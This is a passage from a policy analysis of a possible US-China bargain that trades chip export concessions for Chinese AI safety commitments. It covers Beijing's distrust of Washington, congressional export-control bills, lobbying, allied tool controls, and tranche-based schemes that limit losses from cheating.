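Some of this was probably pressure on Nvidia. A contributor to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*, a September 2025 discussion among China specialists, thought Beijing was pressuring the company to gain leverage over Jensen Huang, who seemed to have influence with Trump. But the fear of hidden functions has outlasted that quarrel. In May 2026, researchers at a Fudan University centre on AI governance complained in *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* that the H200 rule, which sends each shipment through the United States for testing, had heightened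 Chinese concern about tampering.

A deal would run into the same fear. American negotiators would want location checks on the chips, which could show whether China was reselling them, but the Chinese regulator suspects that those checks are a back door.

### Iran's experience

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is the best-known case of Washington abandoning a bargain of this kind. Iran limited its nuclear programme, and the other parties, including China, lifted sanctions. Trump withdrew in May 2018 and reimposed American sanctions, although international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying.

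China was therefore a party to the deal when it collapsed. At a later meeting of American and Chinese specialists, a Chinese expert said American unilateralism had greatly reduced the credibility of American power, according to the EastWest Institute.

President Biden tried to revive the Iran nuclear agreement in 2021. By then, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2021), the biggest obstacle was the nuclear progress Iran had made since the American withdrawal. Iran had also reluctantly accepted that it would not get relief from all of Trump's sanctions. A broken AI deal could be as hard to restore. If China held back some models in exchange for chips and Washington then cut off the chips, Chinese developers would release the models, and nobody could recall them when a later president wanted the deal again.

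The precedent got worse in 2026. American and Israeli forces struck Iran on 28 February while Washington and Tehran were still negotiating. American officials said they had negotiated in good faith, but Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, told ABC News that the United States had "attacked us in the middle of negotiation" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, called the timing unacceptable (Xinhua, *US, Israeli strikes on Iran during negotiations 'unacceptable'*, 2026). A day later, Araghchi told Wang that this was the second time Washington had gone to war during talks (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Wang Yi Has a Phone Call with Iranian Foreign Minister*, 2026).

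Wang was talking about Iran, so it is an inference that Chinese officials apply the lesson to chips. Iran is also an imperfect guide to China's position, because Iran had few ways to hurt the United States, whereas China can restrict rare earths. Whatever Beijing concluded about American good faith, it kept negotiating. Ten weeks after the strikes, it received Trump and agreed to an AI dialogue.

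### Does Washington mean it?

Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who runs the AI Policy Network, an American advocacy group, quotes an unnamed Beijing counterpart as saying that nuclear coordination "did not end well for the Soviet Union". The remark implies that an agreement with Washington can contribute to a country's defeat by it. Most historians would explain the Soviet collapse first by the country's economy and politics, but a Chinese adviser who partly blames nuclear coordination will look for a trap in any American offer.

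In Beall's Townhall account, his counterparts next complained about export controls, limits on remote access to compute, and blacklistings, always in that order. They knew American bills by their sponsors' names. Then they asked to move the conversation from competition to managing risk. Beall took this as proof that pressure works, and recommended tightening the controls while cooperating on a few shared dangers. His account also suggests that the same people who distrust arms control want to talk about AI risk.

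State media and officials have put the suspicion more bluntly. Before the September 2026 talks, Yuyuan Tantian warned that talks on AI safety could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise, according to Thorbecke's *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (2026). In July, Xi called for AI to stay under human control but opposed "overstretching the national security concept". MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes a passage in which he also asked for stronger measures against loss of control. Xi evidently accepts that the risk exists but objects to Washington deciding what security requires.

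American officials have given Beijing reasons to doubt that the offer would last. Bessent said Washington would build its own best practices and "U.S. values" into the rules for AI models, then spread them worldwide. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said after the May summit that it would be "dumb" to sell America's best technology to a country that could copy it and leap ahead. The Fudan researchers quote both men. They see Washington's selective approvals as a compromise between keeping the Chinese market and preventing China from catching up. They call chips the most "readily verifiable test" of each side's sincerity in the AI talks.

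Washington then announced the limits on remote access three days before the Shenzhen meeting. China's foreign ministry called them "typical economic coercion" that ran counter to the two sides' common understandings (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The commerce ministry said they departed from the two leaders' consensus and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). If Beijing believes the truce ruled out new controls, as one person told Reuters early in the year, it will see the November rule as a broken promise. Washington evidently does not think it made that promise. The two governments had a similar disagreement in 1992 over whether China's missile pledge covered the M-11.

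Complaining about American bad faith can also help Beijing get better terms. McGuire thinks Beijing treats Washington's wish for talks as a chance to extract concessions, according to Domino Theory. That may be true of the diplomats, but it doesn't explain as well why Chinese scholars who want cooperation raise similar doubts.

### What Chinese supporters of a deal ask for

AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises what four sets of Chinese scholars wrote in favour of cooperation around the May 2026 summit. None of them asks for chips in that summary.

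Cai Cuihong, deputy director of the Fudan centre, wants the two sides to exchange methods for testing models and reporting incidents on a reciprocal basis. She says China would not accept "being folded passively" into reviews that the United States had designed alone. She also wants a short list of high-risk subjects, such as cyberattacks and loss of control over autonomous systems, and a place for developing countries.

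Cai also warns that AI security "should not become an all-purpose justification" for restricting open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange. That matters for Mallaby's proposal, which depends on both countries stopping the release of dangerous open-weight models. Cai's wording leaves room for a narrow limit on the most dangerous models, but she would resist a broad limit.

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University would extend the agreement on human control of nuclear weapons to Britain, France and Russia, and add detailed methods for assessing risk. He thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, so he wants the United States and China to agree on red lines instead.

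His colleague Xiao is the most specific about American conduct. She asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue, to stop describing every AI development as rivalry, and to let researchers meet without fear of losing a visa later. She would start with emergency contact points at the relevant agencies. She also criticises Beijing for not saying publicly what it wants from the talks.

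Xiao asks for a pause in new controls, which is much less than Mallaby's sweetener and would not require Washington to allow any more shipments. The November rule failed her test because it came in the month the next session of the dialogue was due. If Washington cannot hold off on new controls for a few weeks, Beijing has little reason to expect it to keep supplying chips for years.

Scholars writing partly for foreigners may ask for less than Chinese officials would. The Carnegie Endowment, which calls the proposed exchange "chips for safety", says the Chinese delegation in Geneva in 2024 wanted the export controls lifted. Su Liuqiang of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, writing for the National Committee on American Foreign Policy (NCAFP, 2026), listed technology, trade and Taiwan as Beijing's three main subjects for the May summit.

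Imposing equal obligations on American laboratories would do the most to settle Beijing's doubts about Washington's sincerity. If OpenAI and Anthropic had to pass the same tests before release as DeepSeek and Alibaba, with the same penalties, Beijing could hardly call the rules containment. The rules would burden Chinese developers too. Thorbecke cites a count by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based research group, that found only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety results with any release in the past year. But Washington would have to impose the rules at home, and Trump resisted guardrails in September.

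### A new dependence

Even a sincere offer could be a bad one for China. After Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia, debate in China turned to the risk of running critical infrastructure on foreign technology. ThePrint, an Indian news site, summed up the debate as "autonomy over access".

Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) gives this worry a fuller argument. Its authors examined a draft American rule that leaked in March 2026 and would have sorted the whole world's purchases of AI chips by size:

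- Buyers of fewer than about 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips could qualify for an exemption, possibly on condition that the chips reported their location.
- Larger buyers would need prior approval, and might have to disclose their customers and admit American inspectors.
- For more than 200,000 chips, the buyer's government would have to give security assurances, and the buyer would have to invest in American AI.

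The Commerce Department withdrew the draft eight days after the leak, and a White House official said it did not reflect Trump's position. The Fudan researchers still saw it as part of a pattern. They point to the United Arab Emirates, which removed Huawei equipment and promised to invest about $1.4 trillion in the United States while it was seeking chips. If a friendly country conceded that much, they have reason to wonder what Washington would ask of China.

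They also read the H200 policy as a more efficient way to compete, because cutting a rival off completely speeds up its own chip industry, while selling it limited numbers of weaker chips could keep it a "long-term follower". On this view, the generosity of an American offer to ease the controls is a reason to distrust it. Kessler's statement that H200 sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem is consistent with their reading.

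The other Fudan article concludes that China is unlikely to accept "conditional approval" in place of fair market access, or to build critical computing on a supply chain that others can cut. It adds that Chinese firms made more than 41% of the AI accelerator chips shipped in China in 2025, so refusing such terms has become easier.

China would depend less on American suppliers if the United States offered something that strengthens Chinese production, such as lithography machines or enough memory delivered at the start to last through a cutoff. These are the goods that American officials are least willing to give up. Equal rules for American laboratories would not reduce that dependence, and a law guaranteeing sales of Nvidia chips would increase it by tying Chinese developers more closely to Nvidia's software.

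Beijing might accept finished chips for a limited purpose, as it has considered doing with H200s for training. Because the chips would be a supplement it could lose without much harm, it would probably promise little in return.

### After January 2029

The offer might not last because Trump could reverse himself, or whoever takes office when his term ends in January 2029 could withdraw it. A contributor to NCAFP's collection warned before the May summit that "big, flashy deals" could leave the relationship more precarious under the next administration.

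Beijing may not expect a different president to be a better partner either. Another ChinaFile contributor wrote that China believes the United States will try to thwart its technological progress whoever is president. The Brookings analysis *Why Beijing isn’t taking the bait with Trump* (Hass, 2026) found that China was building its long-term strength rather than seeking breakthroughs with Trump.

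Doubt that the offer will last would reduce what Beijing gives in return for a concession that arrives in stages. Suppose Washington promises four equal yearly shipments, and Beijing puts the chance of cancellation at one in four each year after the first. To Beijing, the four shipments are then worth 1 + 0.75 + 0.56 + 0.42, or about 2.7 guaranteed shipments. If it puts the chance at one in two, they are worth less than two. These figures are only illustrative, but staging the shipments as a precaution would reduce what Washington can ask for in return.

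If the United States delivered all the chips before China had to carry out its safety commitments, Beijing would not need to worry about a later president stopping shipments. Washington accepted that order in the October 1994 missile agreement, when it lifted sanctions before China's new promise took effect. With chips, though, Washington would again fear that China would break its commitments, because it would have nothing left to withhold.

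A statute would reassure Beijing more than a BIS rule, which the next administration could rewrite without notice, or an agreement like the Iran deal, which Congress never approved. Chinese officials would still know from 1998 that Congress can take away what a president has offered. Some lawmakers have also introduced bills that, according to a Fudan paper, would write restrictions into law.

Allied signatures would give Beijing only limited assurance. Britain, France and Germany stayed in the Iran agreement after Washington left, but European companies largely pulled out of Iran to avoid American sanctions. Because BIS can block South Korean sales of memory, a promise from Seoul to supply it would hold only as long as Washington agreed. A Dutch signature would give somewhat more assurance, because the Dutch government issues ASML's licences itself. But a House committee has advanced the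 MATCH Act, which aims to bring allied controls on chipmaking tools into line with American ones.

The weakest assurance is a promise not to impose new controls. Bessent said of the September 2025 TikTok framework that "what they got was the promise of things that won't happen". Two weeks after officials announced the framework, BIS issued the affiliates rule, and China answered with its widest rare earth controls yet.

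## Could an American president deliver the concession?

In early December 2026 a president could still ease almost every chip control without asking Congress. That might change within weeks, because House and Senate leaders had agreed to put three export-control bills into the annual defence bill.

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and Congress has delegated part of that power to the executive branch. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) counts four comprehensive statutes since 1949 on exports of civilian goods with military uses. The latest, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, sets no performance limit for AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the limits on chips, memory and chipmaking tools by rule, so a president can have BIS rewrite them. Just over five weeks passed between Trump's H200 announcement and the rule that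 carried it out.

Without Congress, a president cannot make a concession outlast the administration or loosen anything that Congress itself has restricted, as it did with satellites in 1998. Mallaby's deal would also limit what American developers may publish, which would probably require a new law.

The payments on H20 and H200 sales have a weaker legal basis than the licences. The Constitution forbids any "Tax or Duty" on exports, and the 2018 act bars BIS from charging a fee for considering a licence application. In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exporters because it rose with the value of the cargo rather than with the services they used. The payments are a share of revenue, so they also rise with the value of the goods sold.

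Trump called the 25% payment on the H200 a tariff, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The label may matter because TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan and they pass through an American laboratory on the way to China, so the government can collect the money as an import duty. Khawam notes that critics dispute the tariff's legality too. The companies that pay have little reason to sue, since they would rather pay and sell the chips than not sell them. A Chinese safety commitment would avoid the dispute because it is neither a tax nor a fee.

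### The bills in Congress

Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Chris Coons, a Democrat, introduced the SAFE Chips Act in early December 2025, days before Trump approved H200 sales to China. The bill would have required BIS to refuse China any chip better than those it already allowed, for 30 months. Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports* groups it with the AI OVERWATCH Act, which soon advanced further in Congress.

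Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced that bill on 18 December with six Republican cosponsors, as the official text shows (U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Oversight of Verified Exports and Restrictions on Weaponizable Advanced Technology* (2025)). His committee passed it by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. The January version sorted chips by power:

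- For chips in the H200's class, the Commerce Department would notify two committees 30 days before approving a licence, and Congress could block the sale by joint resolution.
- For stronger chips, such as the best Blackwells, it would have to refuse every licence, with no waiver.
- It would also have to refuse any chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 that reached the H200's class, so that Nvidia could not design another H20.

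Congress has reviewed arms sales by the first of these procedures since 1976. The president can veto the resolution, so Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to stop a sale the president is determined to make. Members have introduced about 300 resolutions against arms sales, and none has blocked a sale. Khawam explains that Congress applies its real pressure earlier, when the State Department informally shows committees its plans. If a committee's chair or senior minority member objects, the department usually holds off. If the Commerce Department did the same, one hostile senator in either role could stall a shipment that the United States owed China under a safety deal.

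Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, proposed a much stricter rule in August 2025. According to the summary on Congress.wiki, no advanced chip could go to China unless Congress passed a resolution approving that shipment. Mast's bill would let an H200 sale through if Congress did nothing, while Krishnamoorthi's would stop it. A deal with yearly deliveries could survive Mast's rule, but it would have little chance if both houses had to approve each delivery.

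The GAIN AI Act, from the Republican senator Jim Banks, would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones. It passed the Senate in 2025, but negotiators dropped it from the final defence bill after Nvidia and the White House lobbied against it. BIS later put a milder version of the idea into its January 2026 rule, which makes exporters certify that sales to China delay no American order. In July 2026 Banks got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's next defence bill, as WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported. (NDAA stands for National Defense Authorization Act.)

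*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which retells Bloomberg's reporting, gives the fullest account of the version of the AI OVERWATCH Act that negotiators settled on. The Act would ban Blackwell-class sales for at least 18 months, keep the 30-day review for other advanced chips and restrict Chinese firms' use of chips in foreign data centres. If Trump signed it in late December, the ban could end around June 2028, leaving him a few months of his present term to offer Blackwells.

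The Chip Security Act, introduced in 2025 by Republican Senator Tom Cotton, would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sold abroad. If it became law, a president could no longer offer China chips without the tracking that Beijing suspects is a back door.

The House version of the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking tools, dates from 2 April 2026 and passed committee on 22 April with 19 Republican and 9 Democratic cosponsors, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). Its Senate sponsors are Democrats Chuck Schumer and Andy Kim and Republicans Pete Ricketts and Jim Risch. Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* names five Chinese companies whose factories would lose foreign tools and servicing, including Huawei, SMIC and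 the memory maker CXMT. The bill would also ban immersion lithography machines, the best that ASML may still sell in China, from the entire country.

According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, the act would stop any later president from acting alone to loosen the existing tool controls. Tom's Hardware reports in *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* that negotiators softened the act by removing a blanket ban on one kind of etching tool. Faisal says they also replaced a ban on servicing restricted tools with a requirement for American permission.

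On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. In *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, McGuire (2026) expected all three bills to become law by the end of the year. If they do, a president's room to bargain will shrink unevenly.

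| Concession | What a president could do in early December 2026 | If the three bills pass as reported |
|---|---|---|
| H200s | License them | License them after a 30-day review by Congress |
| Blackwell chips | License them | Nothing for at least 18 months |
| High-bandwidth memory sold separately | Relax the 2024 rule | No reported change |
| Immersion lithography machines | Lift American objections, leaving the decision to the Dutch | Nothing |
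| Servicing of restricted tools | Allow it, as Dutch and Japanese rules do | License it |
| Rented compute abroad | License it or relax the November rule | Act only within limits set by statute |

Of the goods Beijing probably wants most, the president could still offer memory chips but not new lithography machines. Servicing for chipmaking tools would remain as a smaller offer, though its value is uncertain. ChinaTalk reports that some experts expect China's foreign-made tools to stop working within a year without servicing. But most of the engineers who service the tools in China are Chinese and could continue under a new employer. Spare parts, such as the lasers in lithography machines, would be harder to replace.

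A president who disliked the bills would have few ways round them. Trump could veto the defence bill, but when he did that in December 2020, Congress overrode him nine days later. He could sign it and enforce it loosely, as ChinaTalk suggests, much as he repeatedly postponed the statutory ban on TikTok in 2025. That would be a poor basis for a deal with China, because BIS could not lawfully license a sale that the statute forbade, and an exporter that went ahead anyway could face prosecution under the next administration.

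Limits set by Congress can be useful to a president in a negotiation. According to ChinaTalk, Bessent thanked Congress for a law on American investment in China because it let him tell his Chinese counterparts he was "happy to refer things to the Hill". Beijing may also retaliate less against a limit that Trump did not choose. But these benefits help a president refuse a concession, and this exchange requires him to be able to grant one.

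Congress could instead write the exchange into law. The Jackson–Vanik amendment of 1974 denied normal tariffs to communist countries that restricted emigration, but let the president waive the penalty, subject to a yearly review. A chip law could allow a similar waiver for a country that kept a safety commitment. The reported terms of the three bills include no such waiver.

### Smuggled chips and a new majority

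A smuggling scandal sped up the bills. In late 2023, three weeks after BIS extended the chip controls to Chinese-owned companies everywhere, the data-centre company Megaspeed passed to a new owner registered in Singapore. According to McGuire, who draws on the New York Times, it became a certified Nvidia cloud provider four days later. It had no customers and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. With a commitment from Alibaba and borrowed money, it then bought billions of dollars' worth of chips. Suppliers shipped them without a licence because Megaspeed was not Chinese on paper. Nvidia reportedly put the company on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but it kept receiving chips from Nvidia's other customers.

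At the Senate Banking Committee's hearing on 3 December, Jensen Huang acknowledged for the first time that smugglers had taken Nvidia's chips into China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls. Senators also questioned him about his undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. McGuire thought the most important question was how many chips had gone to China, and found Huang's answers to it evasive.

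Republicans were as hard on Huang as Democrats. Scott said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix's transcript). Ricketts called for subpoenas of Nvidia's board members (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). The committee authorised a subpoena for Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December. Huang still had friends in the administration. Trump had called twice during Huang's brief absence from Nvidia, and Vice President JD Vance had reassured its board about his return.

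The scandal makes a bargain harder to defend. A president would have to tell Congress that the chips would reach only the buyers named in the deal, soon after a company with almost no money of its own had obtained billions of dollars' worth of chips. BIS, which would run the licensing, has also lost people. *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026) reports that the administration pushed out the head of the bureau's office for technology supply chains in January 2026, and that key staff across the bureau then left or moved.

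Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee and in line to chair it, told the hearing that she would fight in the new Congress to "rein in unlimited development of artificial intelligence". She also backs all three chip bills. According to Faisal, she summed them up as "Don't send chips to China", don't send chipmaking equipment, and tag whatever leaves the United States.

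A deal like Mallaby's needs Washington to support both safety commitments and looser chip controls. The new majority is likely to welcome the commitments but reject looser controls, while Trump has allowed chip sales but resisted safety rules.

### Who lobbies for what

Nvidia's spending on federal lobbying rose nearly sevenfold between 2024 and 2025, according to Bauerle Danzman, who argues that case-by-case licensing rewards companies for cultivating the president. Banks told Huang at the hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to oppose the GAIN AI Act. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026), published on a minor news site, reports that in September 2026 Nvidia and AMD, the other large American designer of AI chips, were pressing the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions of the new defence bill.

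Days before Mast's committee voted, about a dozen conservative influencers attacked the bill over two days in very similar words. Two made the same typing error, which suggests a shared script. Nobody has established who paid for the campaign, if anyone did, and Nvidia has not confirmed any connection to it. David Sacks, then the White House official in charge of AI policy, openly agreed with a post calling the bill an assault on presidential authority. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, wanted a "clean" defence bill that would not harm the chip industry (Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*).

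Toolmakers have different interests in the MATCH Act. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China, so the act would cost it a great deal. American toolmakers such as Lam Research and Applied Materials are already barred from servicing advanced Chinese factories, while ASML and Tokyo Electron have earned money there. The act would at least put the Americans' foreign rivals under the same rules.

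Anthropic, which competes with Chinese AI firms, wants tighter controls. Khawam recalls that Amodei has compared selling AI chips to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Conservative policy groups, including American Compass and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, also want tighter controls, and the foundation's lobbying arm endorsed Mast's bill (FDD Action (2026)).

People who work on AI safety are divided over the export controls. O'Keefe and Belfield would sell chips to countries that passed inspection, while Anthropic and Beall would tighten the controls. No organised lobby in Washington has taken up the exchange, and without a lobby, a deal would depend on the president's own interest.

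### Would a safety price win over the critics?

Many critics of the H20 and H200 sales complained that Washington got only money for them. That complaint covers two different objections, so it does not necessarily mean the critics would accept sales on better terms.

Some critics object to mixing money with security. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) argued that a 15% levy does nothing about the security risk that justified the controls, and invites other companies to pay their way out of them. Bauerle Danzman thinks the administration is auctioning access instead of weighing whether the controls work. A deal for verified limits on dangerous models would answer part of this objection, because Washington would be easing a security measure in return for a security gain. Chatham House also faulted both the Biden and Trump administrations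 for never saying how large a lead would let them relax the controls. A safety deal would set a condition for relaxing them, though not one based on the size of the lead.

Even these critics might hesitate to support a chips-for-safety deal. Chatham House called the choice on risky chips "either all-in or all-out", which leaves no room for allowing sales in exchange for anything. Bauerle Danzman's more fundamental objection is to one-off bargains that replace stable rules, and this deal could easily be another.

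The second objection is to China having the chips. FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025) called the H200 decision a concession to Beijing that would strengthen China's military and set a bad precedent for later talks. McGuire wants a ban on exporting any AI chip to China. Warren told the hearing that she had not met a single American who would let the Chinese military use American AI technology. Her remark is not evidence of public opinion, but a safety commitment would not address the concern she raised. China could keep a promise to test models and withhold dangerous ones from the public, and its army could still use the chips to train its own models.

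The 42 to 2 committee vote slightly overstates the strength of this second group, because members voted to review H200 sales, not to forbid them all. Khawam reads their support as a refusal to let the two governments negotiate the chips away "behind closed doors". A president who brought Congress a written Chinese commitment that inspectors could check, in exchange for a modest number of H200s, might keep enough members' support to avoid a two-thirds vote against the sale. But Beijing has been turning H200s away, so this offer, though the most likely to survive in Congress, is also the least likely to win a serious promise.

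### What the allies would have to agree to

Even if Congress were willing, a president would need help from foreign governments and companies to deliver memory or lithography equipment. The Netherlands, which licenses ASML's exports, tightened its controls in April 2025, and Japan licenses sales by its own toolmakers. BIS can block South Korean memory sales to China, but it cannot order Samsung or SK Hynix to sell there, and both companies have other buyers for scarce memory.

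The allies would have commercial reasons to agree. China has accounted for nearly 30% of ASML's sales, according to Bauerle Danzman, and the Dutch and Japanese governments would find an American request to sell more far easier to accept than the requests they have had since 2022. They might still refuse parts of it on security grounds, especially Japan, which is much closer to China's armed forces.

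The order of events could spoil Dutch and Japanese goodwill. If the MATCH Act becomes law in late December 2026, the Netherlands and Japan will have 150 days, until late May 2027, to match the American controls. If they don't, the Commerce Department will impose the controls itself. According to letters to the Dutch parliament, cited in a reader's comment on ChinaTalk's article, the Dutch trade minister objected that each country should run its own export controls. In 1982, Reagan tried to stop European subsidiaries of American companies from working on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the subsidiaries to continue, and he withdrew the sanctions within months.

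If the allies gave way this time, ASML and Tokyo Electron would lose Chinese customers to satisfy Washington. If a president then traded those restrictions to Beijing for a safety commitment, the allies would have borne losses for a deal they did not make. They would also have to change their rules again, and reimpose the restrictions if China cheated. Chatham House warned in 2025 that selling exemptions for money would weaken the security argument Washington had used to persuade the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. A safety deal would be easier to explain to them, provided they heard about it before Beijing did.

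South Korea also has a grievance. The Biden administration's diffusion framework would have given it easy access to American AI chips, but Bauerle Danzman reports that it now faces conditions that include investing in American data centres. Washington would be asking Seoul to help China's chip industry while Seoul was still bargaining for access to American chips.

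## How could an exchange be built so that either side can stop it?

Even if a president won over Congress and the allies, Washington would want to be able to stop delivering if China cheated, and Beijing would want to be able to stop complying if Washington cut off the goods. How easily either could stop depends mainly on what Washington delivers, because some concessions end the day it withdraws them and others keep benefiting China for years.

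### From a pause to a lithography machine

This table runs from the concession that Washington could most easily take back to the one it could hardly take back at all.

| Concession | How Washington would stop it | What China would keep |
|---|---|---|
| A pause on new controls | Issue the next rule | Time to prepare |
| Rented remote access | End the licence and have the provider cut off the customer | Models already trained |
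| Memory or tool servicing, in instalments | Withhold the next delivery or visit | Delivered memory, and tools that run until they need repair |
| Chips in tranches | Refuse the next licence | Every delivered chip, for its working life |
| Lithography tools | Block parts and servicing, with Dutch help | The machines, and the skill to run them |

A pause is easy to end because BIS can publish a rule without notice. But the two sides could easily disagree about whether a particular measure breaks it. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* recounts that the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian firms on 23 November 2026. Washington would call that enforcement of existing rules, while Beijing could call it a new control. A workable pause would need a list of the measures it covers.

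Rented compute is the next easiest to withdraw. RAND's *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025) argued that chips cannot be recovered once sold, whereas a cloud provider can cut off a customer at any time, and each contract renewal is a chance to negotiate. Just Security also saw rented compute, along with exports of American models, as a source of lasting leverage.

Washington has less power to cut off Chinese customers who rent chips abroad. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) reports that Chinese customers had reserved much of South-East Asia's data-centre capacity on contracts of five to seven years. Under the November rule, data centres that already served such customers must get a licence or "face future export restrictions", as quoted by Morrison Foerster. Washington can therefore deny a foreign operator new chips more easily than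 it can shut off those already running. Most of this problem would go away if Chinese developers had to rent from American cloud companies on contracts that end when the licence does.

Rhodium Group estimated how such a channel might affect the American lead in compute. With Chinese rentals routed through the big American cloud companies, the compute installed in the United States in 2030 would be five times what is available to Chinese firms if China's own chip production disappoints, and three times if it goes well. With strict enforcement and no more H200 licences, the figures are 17 times and five times. Renting would thus reduce the American lead most if Chinese chipmaking fails, which is also when Chinese firms would depend most on access that Washington could end.

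Tan warned in May that Washington could use cloud access as leverage only once, because cutting it off would push Beijing to do without American compute. Now that Washington has cut it off, developers would probably keep a Chinese alternative ready even if rentals were licensed again, so each renewal would matter less to them than RAND expected. The offer would at least be simple to make, because the same department is involved in both the rule and the talks. The Treasury wrote the November rule with the National Security Council, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), and Bessent, who runs the Treasury, also leads the AI talks.

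Memory ranks above finished chips because Huawei needs new stacks for every processor it builds, so a cutoff would stop production and not just growth. The instalments would have to be small enough to prevent a large stockpile, which would delay the effect of a cutoff. At Epoch AI's ratio, a million stacks a quarter would supply 100,000 to 200,000 Ascend processors. Huawei now builds a little under 190,000 processors a quarter that use such memory, so it could stockpile the excess from shipments much larger than a million stacks. Servicing is similar, because a tool that misses one visit keeps working but a tool that misses a year of visits may not.

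Chips come fourth because refusing the next tranche doesn't affect those already delivered, which buyers replace only every three to four years, according to RAND. Lithography tools come last because they stay in use longest and keep producing chips that carry no American conditions. They are also probably what Beijing wants most.

### Fifty thousand chips a quarter

Tranches limit the damage from cheating, and a worked example shows by how much. The numbers are invented. Suppose Washington promises 400,000 H200s over two years, in eight quarterly tranches of 50,000. Beijing would probably want something better than the H200, but each one counts as one H100-equivalent, which keeps the arithmetic simple. BIS licenses each tranche only after confirming a Chinese step:

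1. For the first tranche, the commerce ministry requires a licence to publish the weights of any model above an agreed danger threshold.
2. For the second, Chinese developers run agreed tests on their strongest models and give the results to a joint group of experts.
3. For the third, Beijing hands over a register showing where the delivered chips are, and allows location checks.
4. For each later tranche, the register matches the checks and no company has published a forbidden model in the past quarter.

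If China starts cheating, Washington keeps shipping until it finds out. The most it can lose is the tranche size multiplied by the number of quarters that detection takes, rounded up:

| Time to detect the cheating | H200s shipped meanwhile | Equivalent in Huawei's 2026 output |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 months | 50,000 | 3 weeks |
| 6 months | 100,000 | 6 weeks |
| 1 year | 200,000 | 12 weeks |
| 2 years or more | 400,000 | 24 weeks |

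A forbidden open-weight release would fall in the top row, because outsiders would notice it within days. Resold chips might fall in the top two rows once location checks are running. A secret training run could fall in the bottom row, where tranches give no protection. Nobody has measured these detection times. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes checks that governments and companies could put in place in about a year to track where chips are, who uses them and for what. Those checks don't exist yet. Ansari points out that export controls rely on someone being able to verify what happens after a sale but don't make that possible.

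Smaller, more frequent tranches help only when detection is fast. If Washington shipped about 16,700 chips a month instead of a quarterly tranche and found a breach within a month, China would have received a third as many chips during the breach. If the breach took a year to find, China would still have received 200,000. When detection is slow, the only protection is to ship fewer chips in total, which also makes the deal worth less to Beijing.

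Renting would reduce China's gain from cheating much more. If cheating goes unnoticed for a year and a sold chip works for four, selling 200,000 chips would give China 800,000 chip-years of use. Renting out the same chips, with 50,000 added each quarter, and cutting them off at the end of the year would give it 125,000. Even with 90 days' notice, the period that BIS gave existing data centres in November, the total would be 175,000.

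The limit on losses can fail in two other ways. One is that unused licences could accumulate, since Beijing has often kept licensed chips out of the mainland. If China could save up four licences, it could use them to take 200,000 chips in a single quarter and then break its promise. Each licence should therefore expire at the end of its quarter.

The other problem is the end of the schedule. A promise not to publish weights is worth little if China keeps it for 21 months and breaks it in the 22nd. By then Washington would have shipped all eight tranches and have nothing left to withhold. The formula counts only chips sent after the cheating starts, so it understates the loss from a breach that undoes the benefit of all earlier compliance. The remedy is to have no last tranche. China would need replacements as the early chips wear out or become outdated, and Washington would continue selling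 them as long as China kept its promise.

### If Washington stops after the second tranche

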